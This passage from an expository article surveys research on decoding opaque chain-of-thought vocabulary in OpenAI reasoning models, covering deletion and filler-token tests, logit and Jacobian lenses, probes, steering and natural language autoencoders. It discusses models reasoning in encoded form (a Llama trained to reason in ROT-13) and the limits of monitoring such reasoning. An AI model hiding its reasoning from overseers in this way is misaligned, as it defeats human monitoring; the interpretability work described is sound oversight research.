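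### Illegible traces from R1

The best-known experiment on removing strange text is in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), which studied whole stretches of unreadable reasoning rather than single words. The open models tested included DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Qwen's QwQ, and smaller models trained on R1's output. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for harder-to-read text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the smaller models about 3.3.

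Jose reported that accuracy fell when a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its trace. This suggests that the illegible parts were useful, but cutting them also shortened the trace and left gaps the model would never have produced. According to Schoen, Jose also reported that paraphrasing the illegible passages restored performance in some cases. This is closer to the gloss test, because a paraphrase can only help if it preserves something useful, unless it adds reasoning of its own.

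Jose also drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions to see whether more legible traces were more often correct. There was very little correlation overall. On many individual questions, more legible traces were correct more often or less often, but these differences largely cancelled out across questions.

The writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and found its traces fluent, suspected that the company hosting the model had caused the R1 gibberish. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts set it up badly. One of Jose's R1 examples includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which looks as if the software had picked tokens almost at random. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on GPQA's science questions with a different host. Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision.

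| | Jose's host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the new host scored above 5. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces had led to wrong answers. On the questions where Jose's traces had been worst, the error rate was 78% with the old host and 48% with the new one. That last comparison overstates the new host's advantage, because the questions were chosen for the old host's bad results, some of which were due to chance. The overall results don't have this problem, and they are hard to explain unless something was wrong with the old host.

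Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also overrated the illegibility of some traces that were readable but hard to follow, though Jose thought this was a smaller problem. Jose still found the experiments on whether models use illegible text interesting, and thought, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depended less on the host.

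Jose also objected to one of nostalgebraist's conclusions, arguing that illegible reasoning can help a model reach the right answer while still being worse than the clear reasoning it could have written instead. nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that the claim was only that R1 would have done better with legible reasoning. The rerun didn't test whether R1 would have done just as well by stopping when the gibberish began, though nostalgebraist suspected it would have.

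The same ambiguity affects any test of "marinade". Deleting the word tests whether it helps the model at all, and replacing it with clear English tests whether it helps more than clear English would. Only the first test matters for decoding, because a word that helps less than clear English can still have a meaning.

R1's gibberish is a poor proxy for o3's vocabulary, because a badly configured server can produce random words but would not produce the same few words across thousands of o3's traces.

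### Strange words in a prompt

People without access to o3's traces tried putting its private terms into their own prompts. A LessWrong user, faul_sname, asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and scattered words like "marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow" through the request. The visible reasoning dealt with the puzzle and didn't mention the words. When faul_sname used words like "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" instead, o3 commented on them and treated "glitch quantum glitch syntax" as a stylistic choice. Another user reported the same result with GPT-5 but hadn't tested it rigorously.

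faul_sname tentatively suggested that the private terms act as padding that pushes o3's activations in some simple direction, and have no meaning or grammar of their own. The same user later came to doubt this because of the fixed phrase that accounts for most uses of "marinade" in one set of transcripts.

Another user repeated the "glitch" prompt and got a much less clear result, in which the only trace of the odd words was a remark about wanting "a more glitchy feel". A sudoku could plausibly have a glitch theme but not a disclaiming one, so o3 might respond to "glitch" for reasons unrelated to its private vocabulary. The user then tried near-synonyms of the private terms, such as "renounce", "sauce" and "visions", and o3 briefly mentioned "renouncing references", which the prompt hadn't asked for. Both users seem to have run each version only once or twice, and they saw summaries of o3's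 reasoning, which could have left out a comment on the strange words.

A more basic objection is that models learn to ignore junk in prompts, such as stray text from a web page, and o3 might have learned to use "marinade" only in its own reasoning. Schoen argues that o3's confusion about the words elsewhere is no principled reason to think it can't use them in its analysis channel.

nostalgebraist has an example that partly answers this. They gave o3 a phrase made of eight of its own terms, beginning "marinade parted illusions", and told it to keep thinking until the meaning was clear. o3 counted letters, looked for synonyms, and tried shifting each letter through the alphabet. Partway through, it fell into a loop, writing the same 14-word string of these terms 14 times, and ended with "(lol)". It then went back to the puzzle without ever connecting the phrase with what it had just written.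 So o3 failed to explain the words even within its own reasoning. But people also use words they can't define, and this loop is the kind of use that nearly everyone expects to be empty.

### Tokens that mean nothing can still help

If deleting "marinade" makes GPT-5 perform worse, the reason might be the loss of a token rather than its meaning. Replacing the word with dots tests this.

For a while, it looked unlikely that filler text could improve a model's answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with strings of dots to test whether the extra computation alone would help, and found that it didn't. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that dots could match a written chain of thought on certain tasks, but only for models that had specifically learned to use them, while Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them.

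Newer models often benefit from filler text without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when text like "Filler: 1 2 3" came before the answer. A commenter asked whether the filler helped only by prompting the model to take more care. When Greenblatt changed or removed the sentence that explained the filler, accuracy stayed between 50.4% and 51.1%.

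In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and required them to answer without any written reasoning.

| | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
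| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

GPT-5.2 is the most relevant model because it comes from the same family as GPT-5. Its results were mixed, and they could have been biased because OpenAI's interface doesn't let a user write the start of the model's reply. GPT-5.5 already scored close to 100% on both tasks, so it had little room to improve.

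The choice of filler mattered. Fibonacci numbers slightly improved Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication, but lists of animals or fruits cut it from about 90% to almost zero because the model wrote long outputs instead of using its short answer format. Replacing a word in GPT-5's trace with "bicycle" could similarly hurt performance by changing the model's general behavior. A deletion test therefore needs several random words and several kinds of filler.

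*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains on other tasks. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Counting or alphabet sequences helped less when scrambled. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, benefited even when it wrote the filler itself.

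Brauer and colleagues also replaced the information that the model had stored at the dots in one problem with the information stored at the dots in a similar problem. In the systems of equations, this changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, although the dots looked identical. So a token can hold intermediate results even when its wording means nothing. If "marinade" works this way, it has no fixed translation, because it would hold something different in every trace.

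Filler can help in ways other than providing extra computation. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on multiplication, the benefit survived when they prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. In a model they had trained to reason about two questions in turn, deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in its place fully restored accuracy, so the model needed something in that position as a cue, regardless of its content. An experimenter who tried only deletion could have wrongly concluded that the content mattered.

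Most of these gains come from models that had to answer immediately. o3 already writes long traces, so a few more tokens may add little. Wang and Reid tested this more directly by giving models traces with the numbers blanked out. Wordier versions of the reasoning raised accuracy somewhat, but filler of the same length did not. When they compared shorter and longer traces that followed the same plan, extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models, and where it did help, the useful additions checked the work. So extra computation is a rather weak explanation for "marinade" in a long trace, though nobody has tested it on o3.

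### Do the words do any work?

Some readers think the private terms are accidents that training reinforced because they happened to appear in successful attempts. One commenter compares them to the superstition of a basketball player who always eats the same breakfast before a game because he ate it before two great ones. Baherwani and colleagues provide some support for this view, since they found that training can create a strong preference for particular words without much benefit from them. They trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication with many kinds of filler to choose from and scored only the answers. After about 30 steps, the model had settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits, although choosing its own filler barely improved its results.

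A comment on 1a3orn's typology suggests that some words may fall between filler and meaningful vocabulary. The commenter sometimes silently chants "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics, and a model might similarly use a token to switch into a kind of thinking. If "marinade" works this way, deleting it would change the model's behaviour, and substituting an English synonym would not restore that behaviour. The best gloss would describe what the word does, such as "start planning", rather than offer a replacement phrase.

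Schoen thinks it "almost certainly true" that the long identical repetitions do nothing, and is certain that some uses of these words have an effect. He expects that removing fifty repetitions of "marinade illusions" would make little difference, but that removing "Myself" or "Redwood" from some traces would do harm. He has called for tests that delete the words and resample, and expects the results to vary by case.

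nostalgebraist agrees about the loops, and also thinks that deleting the terms entirely would probably damage o3, because it learned to reason with them around. But they see the vocabulary as the product of a poorly constrained training process and doubt that capable reasoning needs anything like it. In their experience, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models are all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from other companies' models without finding anything similar, and argues that o3 and the GPT-5 models are too closely related to count as separate evidence. After the rerun of Jose's experiment, that leaves one family of models as the main example.

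Schoen replies that other developers may have trained their models to write readable traces, openly or by accident, so clear English from those models doesn't show what happens without that training. He also thinks rewarding only answers tends to change what some words mean, as with "watchers", which is a narrower claim than that models develop a new language. nostalgebraist objects that if illegible traces count as support for Schoen's view and legible ones are attributed to hidden countermeasures, then no model's traces could count against it.

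The researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) question more generally whether a chain of thought is meaningful at all. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago says there is no guarantee that it is.

A deletion test on o3 could settle part of this dispute. The test would use hard questions and remove isolated uses of "illusions" or "overshadow" before o3 had settled on an answer. If this did no more harm than removing ordinary words nearby, it would cast serious doubt on Schoen's view of those words. The idea that they are pure padding would be in doubt if removing them did more harm and only certain replacements repaired it. Neither result would show that a model needs such words to reason well. Testing that would require training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses reward for using them.

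## Reading activations with the logit lens and probes

Deleting "marinade" could show that GPT-5 depends on the word, but researchers would need the model's activations to find out what it computes when it writes or reads the word. Schoen's group had no public results from GPT-5's activations when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published any since. The available evidence comes from other models: one that researchers taught to reason in a cipher, some that reason without writing words, and ordinary models processing ordinary English.

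### Turning a middle layer into words

A model normally converts an activation into word probabilities only after its last layer. The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one token position, the lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

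The function norm rescales the activation, as the model does before its own last step. The output matrix $W_U$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the activation by a token's row, number by number, and adding up the results gives that token's score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

A toy model might have three words and two numbers in each activation, with rows (2, 0) for "must", (0, 2) for "sauce" and (1, 1) for "maybe". If we leave out the rescaling, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives "must" a score of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, "sauce" a score of 1 and "maybe" a score of 2. The softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, then divides each result by their total to get probabilities of about 0.67 for "must", 0.09 for "sauce" and 0.24 for "maybe".

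*U-Space* (2026) notes that the logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. This is a reasonable approximation near the output, where few layers remain. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), it often fails in earlier layers because the information isn't yet in the form that the output matrix decodes. Suppose a middle layer of the toy model stores the same two numbers in reverse order, as (0.5, 1.5). The logit lens would then give "sauce" 0.67 and "must" 0.09, and a reader might conclude that the model's reasoning was about food.

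The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues developed, corrects this by learning a translation for each layer. It replaces $h_\ell$ with

$$h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$$

before the output step. Training adjusts the numbers in $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the prediction from layer $\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the toy model, the tuned lens would learn to swap the two numbers back. The training is cheap for anyone who has the model's weights. For *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), it took about 65 million tokens of text for each of three open models with eight or nine billion parameters.

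### The next word gets in the way

Both lenses mainly show what the model is about to write, which may not be what the current word means. In METR's line from GPT-5, a colon follows "marinade", so even a perfectly accurate lens on "marinade" might show ":" in every late layer, which wouldn't show what the word means. Even if "requirement" ranked first, GPT-5 might be about to write that word.

The tuned lens is particularly prone to this because it is trained to match the final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tended to "skip ahead" to the output when one of Anthropic's Claude models was reasoning without writing out its steps. They considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps.

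Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes, either immediately or later. For each layer, they averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathrm{average}\left(\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right), \qquad s \ge t.$$

Here $z_s$ is the last layer's activation at position $s$, which is $t$ or later. The derivative describes how $z_s$ changes when the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ changes. The lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual output step. Averaging over many prompts identifies the words an activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular sentence.

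In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top entry in a range of layers was "orange", with "fruit" and "thinking" also on the list. In the last few layers, the top entry was "edly", the rest of the word. Different layers at a single position can therefore carry a thought and the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the informative range for this model at roughly 38% to 92% of the way through its layers. Anyone applying the lens to "marinade" should therefore focus on the middle layers and distrust the last few.

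Finding a word in a lens readout is also weaker evidence if the search was wide. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* counted a concept as present if its first token was among the top 100 in any layer at either of two positions. One of its models, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the rule covers 64 lists of 100 tokens. If the lists were random, any given token would appear in at least one of them about 5% of the time. A researcher who tried twenty glosses for "marinade" under this rule would expect one to match by chance, and more if the glosses fitted the topic of the trace.

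Not finding a word is also weak evidence. If the logit lens doesn't show "requirement" at "marinade", the concept could still be there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether the logit lens could detect the answer a model had settled on during its reasoning, and compared it with Patchscopes, a method in which a language model interprets an activation placed in a new prompt. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the other steps, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens missed it.

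### Before, on and after the word

A term's meaning could show up at three places in a trace, and each needs a different comparison.

The word before "marinade" in METR's line is "ensure". GPT-5's output probabilities at "ensure" would show, without the logit lens, which other words were likely there. If "compatibility" and "requirement" were almost as probable as "marinade", that would suggest what kind of noun GPT-5 was predicting. But "that" and "the" would probably rank highly too, and neither is a synonym for "marinade".

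It would be more interesting if "requirement" ranked first in the middle layers at "ensure" and "marinade" overtook it in the late layers. That would suggest GPT-5 represented an ordinary concept before producing its private word for it. We can check this against other places where GPT-5 wrote "must ensure" and continued in plain English. If "requirement" also ranked first in the middle layers there, it probably came from the phrase "must ensure" and had nothing to do with "marinade".

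At the position of "marinade", the earliest layers encode little more than the token's identity. Later layers combine it with the preceding text, and the last ones predict what follows. Cooking words could appear in some layers simply because GPT-5 learned the ordinary meaning first. An experimenter should compare the readings with those for "requirement" and "bicycle" in the same sentence. If the tokenizer splits the word, the reading should come from the last piece, because the model hasn't processed the whole word before then.

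A concept can also remain readable in a model's activations while the model processes unrelated text. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used this to find the activation pattern for a concept that takes several tokens. They told a model to remember the concept, followed it with "The capital of France is Paris", and recorded the activations on that sentence. They then subtracted the usual activations at those positions. To test the method, they split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the resulting patterns with the known patterns for the whole words. The closest match was the correct word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time across five open models.

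The same procedure would probably give the wrong answer for "marinade", because a model told to remember that concept is likely to represent a sauce. Instead, the experimenter would have to put the unrelated sentence after a passage from a real trace, then repeat the test with "marinade" deleted to see how much of the pattern came from the rest of the passage.

Patterns for whole phrases would still be useful because a good gloss may not fit in one token. If a lens shows "black", a reader can't tell whether it means a black hole or black coffee. Gong and colleagues used such clues to generate candidate phrases, then ranked the phrases by how well their patterns matched the original activation. Their full method placed the right concept in the top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of test prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When they added the right concept to the list, the figure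 rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so coming up with candidates was clearly the harder part. For "marinade", readers and GPT-5 itself have already suggested candidates such as "hard requirement" and "let it soak".

### A model that reasons in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025) ran the experiment closest to decoding a private vocabulary from activations, in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They mention GPT-5's "marinade" as an early sign of opaque reasoning, but they studied an open model they had taught a much simpler code.

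The model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Fang and Marks collected its responses to ordinary user prompts and converted the reasoning, but not the answers, into ROT-13. This cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "must" becomes "zhfg". They then fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these responses. They had first asked several open models to reason in ROT-13, but this didn't work.

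The test had 50 questions, each requiring two intermediate steps. One was to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. When the researchers decoded its traces, allowing for small spelling mistakes, they found the right person in 73.5% of them and the right state in 83.7%.

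The researchers then applied the logit lens to every word of the encoded reasoning and measured how likely the lens was to show the English word the model was encoding at that point. The lens did poorly at layer 40 of 80 and best around layer 58. In a trace about Theodore Roosevelt, the readout from layer 40 begins "cul IL autiful Molly ahoma asked". By layer 60, many phrases are readable, including "let me break" and "the capital city Albany".

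The lens shows what a model is about to write. That makes it misleading on "marinade", but it helped here because this model seems to have represented the next word in English before encoding it. Some entries were associations rather than translations, though. "TR" and "Rough" appear around Roosevelt's name, presumably from his initials and his cavalry regiment, the Rough Riders.

To rebuild whole transcripts, Fang and Marks took the logit lens's top word at each position and dropped repeats. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned the result into readable English, and a 70-billion-parameter one scored from 0 to 10 how closely it matched the true reasoning. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much better than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 barely improved on layer 58 alone, but discarding its low-confidence words helped considerably.

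The readable versions also contain errors that the raw lens output doesn't. When asked who was US secretary of state in 2009, the model correctly answered Hillary Clinton. The lens output includes "Cond" several times, as well as "Clinton" and "Obama". "Cond" may mean that the model briefly considered Clinton's predecessor, Condoleezza Rice, or it may be noise. From this, the smaller Llama wrote that Rice held the office in 2009 under George W. Bush, and later in the same text that Clinton held it. In the Sally Ride example, it added that Ride was born in 1951, which is true but never mentioned in the original reasoning. Anyone using such a pipeline as a monitor should keep the raw lens output next to the fluent version.

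Fang and Marks describe the method as unsupervised because it translates without using the cipher. But they chose layer 58 because its output best matched the known English. Without the known English, they could probably still have found a good layer by looking for readable text. Readability wouldn't help determine what "marinade" means, because "requirement" and "sauce" are equally readable.

Another stand-in is a model that reasons in activations without writing down its steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied two of these. On logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers without the hidden steps. Where the steps were necessary, the researchers could decode the expected reasoning in up to 65% to 93% of the cases the models got right. When they decoded without knowing the expected reasoning, they found a trace they could verify for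 most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. If the same holds for private terms, decoding will be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when a monitor most needs it.

### Why "marinade" is harder than a cipher

Every ROT-13 string has one correct translation regardless of context, so Fang and Marks could score every word and see exactly where the lens failed. "Marinade" may have several senses or none, so an experimenter would have to read the activations at each occurrence separately and check whether the readings fall into the same groups as the senses inferred from context.

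The cipher model's training also made its code easier to read with the logit lens. The model was trained on encoded copies of its own English reasoning, and the training changed its weights in a restricted way. The easiest solution may have been to keep thinking in English and add an encoding step near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge this and warn that a code arising from reinforcement learning might be less closely tied to English. o3's vocabulary came from reinforcement learning, and nobody assigned an English equivalent to each term.

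"Marinade" poses another problem because it is an English word. An English reading of "zhfg" stands out immediately, but the lens may show "marinade" itself from the middle layers onwards because GPT-5 is about to write it. The lens output would look the same whether GPT-5 has a concept of its own with no English equivalent or only settled on the token early.

Comparing training snapshots, as OpenAI did for "watchers", might help by showing how the readings of a word changed. But a model's internal arrangement can also change during training, and *U-Space* points out that a Jacobian lens is specific to one checkpoint. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a lens fitted to the base version of the open model Olmo 3 to its later training stages without refitting it. That makes the readings easy to compare, but a change in the model's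 internal arrangement could look like a change in meaning. Fitting a new lens to each snapshot avoids this problem, but the readings may then differ because the lenses do. For o3, it would be worth trying both methods and checking that ordinary words with stable meanings give stable readings.

### Testing a suspected sense with a probe

A lens produces a list of words and leaves the reader to find a meaning in it. A *probe* tests one proposed meaning. The usual kind multiplies the activation $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

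$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for examples of a concept and close to 0 for other examples.

Fang and Marks built a simpler version for each person and state in their questions. For Sally Ride, they gave the model her name in plain English, recorded the activation on the last token, and subtracted the activations for random words. They then measured how closely the direction of each activation in the encoded trace matched the result. The similarity peaked where the trace mentioned Ride in cipher, and didn't peak in the same way for a random control. The contrast was greatest around layer 20, much earlier than the lens's best layer. This makes sense because such a probe can work however a layer arranges its numbers, whereas the logit lens works only if that arrangement matches the output matrix.

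The pattern came from plain English and still worked on encoded text, so it can't simply reflect spelling. A probe for a private term should likewise be built from plain English and then tested on text that uses the term. To test whether "marinade" means "requirement" in some of its uses, an experimenter with access to GPT-5 could proceed as follows.

1. Label each use of "marinade" by its suspected sense in context, and set the unclear ones aside.
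2. Collect sentences from GPT-5's traces that contain "requirement", "constraint" or "condition", and similar sentences with nouns that mean something else, such as "suggestion".
3. Train the probe on the activations at some of these words and check it on others. If it learned from "requirement" and "constraint", it should also recognise "condition".
4. Choose the layer and the cut-off using only the ordinary words.
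5. Apply the finished probe to "marinade" and see whether it separates the "requirement" uses from the others.

Step 2 uses nouns because a probe trained to distinguish "requirement" from "ponder" might learn to distinguish nouns from verbs. It would then separate "ensure marinade" from "Let's marinade" perfectly without detecting either meaning.

Step 4 guards against choosing a layer whose probe scored well by chance. Suppose there are 40 labelled uses of "marinade", half in each sense. A probe that guesses at random will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The best of 80 independent probes like this would score nearly 70%. A model's layers aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could easily make a useless probe look like a discovery.

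Another check is to shuffle the labels on the ordinary words and repeat the whole procedure many times. An activation in a model the size of the one Fang and Marks used has 8,192 numbers, so a probe has enough weights to fit random labels on a few hundred training examples. With shuffled labels, the scores on "marinade" should average about 50%, and their spread shows how high a score luck can produce. If the real probe scores 80% and one in five shuffled runs does too, the real score could easily be luck.

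Shuffling doesn't reveal whether the probe detects the word's meaning or the words around it. By the middle layers, the activation at "marinade" contains information about nearby words such as "must ensure". The experimenter should therefore train a second classifier on the surrounding text alone, with the target word blanked out. If this classifier scores 79% and the activation probe scores 80%, there is no sign that the activation adds anything. Singh and colleagues used a similar check on claims about introspection.

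For "marinade", the text-only classifier will probably do very well, because the sense labels came from the text. A fairer comparison needs labels from another source, such as what GPT-5 does next. In METR's example, the label could be whether the finished program makes the call named after the colon. Rerunning the probe with "bicycle" in place of "marinade" would also help. If the probe also classifies "ensure bicycle" as a requirement, it is responding to "ensure".

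An experimenter could also work in the opposite direction, by training a probe to recognise "marinade" and then searching ordinary text for other words with similar activations. If "must-have" and "invariant" scored highest, that would support GPT-5's own definition. The search might also turn up a meaning nobody had thought to test.

The output matrix can convert a probe's weights into words. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with probes that predicted a model's answer from its activations before the reasoning was complete. Some of the top words fitted what an "answer feature" might contain, while others were incomprehensible. The researchers removed all tokens with non-alphabetical characters to make the lists easier to interpret. This filter would be risky for a private vocabulary, because the token that explains "marinade" might be a symbol or a piece of code.

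### Checking whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information from which a classifier can recover the concept. It doesn't show that the model's later layers use that information. The usual way to find out is *steering*, which adds the probe's direction $v$ to the activation at some strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

If the model uses the direction to represent a requirement, adding it to the activations should make the model behave as if something were required, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

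*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a probe that failed this check. The probe distinguished cases where a model carried a planted error through its reasoning from cases where it didn't. The researchers added and subtracted the probe's direction in 50 examples, and did the same with four random directions, but none of this changed the model's behaviour. They concluded that the probe "reads a signal it cannot control". This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since the change may have been too small or in the wrong layer. But without the steering test, researchers could easily have mistaken the probe for an explanation of the model's behaviour.

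Results from Claude suggest why this might be common. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a part the Jacobian lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variation. They then had Claude think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in one part of the pattern for a different item before it answered. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder. A probe for "requirement" could score well by detecting the remainder, even though that part has almost no effect on the model's answers. The remainder might still affect other things, such as grammar.

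In the toy model, we can do this kind of swap on the activation (1.5, 0.5), which is 0.75 of the row for "must" plus 0.25 of the row for "sauce". Exchanging the two amounts gives (0.5, 1.5). The probability of "must" falls from 0.67 to 0.09, "sauce" rises from 0.09 to 0.67, and "maybe" stays at 0.24. In a real model, the activation has thousands of numbers, and the swap leaves everything unrelated to the two words unchanged. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in this way, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

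*Patching*, a cruder method, replaces the whole activation with one from another run. An experimenter could copy the activation at "requirement" from a matched sentence to the position of "marinade". The layer matters because patching at the very start would amount to replacing the word in the text, and patching after the last layer would change only the prediction of the next token. If patching in the middle layers left GPT-5's later behaviour unchanged, while a patch from "bicycle" disrupted it, "marinade" and "requirement" would seem to play the same role there.

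Strong interventions can also break the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports both how often steering changed an answer and how often it produced output that the researchers couldn't parse. A steering test of "marinade" would need both figures too, because a program that no longer runs won't make the call to OpenAI's model either. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much damage any disturbance does.

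Removing the concept would be more convincing than adding it. If an experimenter adds a strong "requirement" pattern to the word "bicycle", GPT-5 may start treating the bicycle as compulsory, but that would show nothing about what "bicycle" normally means. The experimenter could instead subtract the pattern from "marinade" in the original trace and see whether GPT-5 stops treating the call as necessary. If "marinade" means "requirement", subtracting the pattern from "requirement" in a matched sentence should have about the same effect. If the subtraction changes GPT-5's behavior for "requirement" but not for "marinade", GPT-5 probably doesn't rely on that meaning when it reads "marinade", however well the probe scored.

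## Translating activations into sentences

GPT-5 used a whole sentence to define "marinade". If a logit lens showed "must" when the model read that word, a reader couldn't tell whether "marinade" meant a rule to follow, a part the program needs, or a deadline. A probe can test for a fuller meaning, but only one that somebody has already proposed.

Gong and colleagues give an example where a phrase reveals more than a single word could. They gave a model two similar puzzles, one containing a contradiction, and it answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Their method found the phrase "contradiction between the statements" in the activations for the faulty puzzle and "youngest person" in those for the sound one. The method ranks a list of candidate phrases, so it can miss a meaning that isn't on the list. A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes an activation in its own words, without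 needing a list.

### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The first verbalizers, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), needed no training. They inserted an activation into a new prompt, and the model described it as if it were a word in the text. The descriptions are fluent but can be wrong, because familiar word associations can override the information in the activation.

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the software rescales the activation to a matching size and adds it at that token's position. Training uses questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which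 words came just before the activation.

There are no known answers for "marinade" to train an oracle on, so it would have to generalise from ordinary text. The question can also suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some simple oracles and found that rewording a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about a memorable brand name. An oracle asked "Does this word mean a requirement?" might well say yes just because the question suggested it.

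### Natural language autoencoders

The main subject of that paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which needs neither questions nor known answers. An NLA pairs a verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

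Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and produces a rebuilt activation $\hat h$. The verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

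Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6), for a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and another into (0, 1), for an error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately. Anthropic's version uses the logarithm of the error, which ranks the descriptions in the same order.

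The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}.$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text leading up to each activation and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" there. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries.

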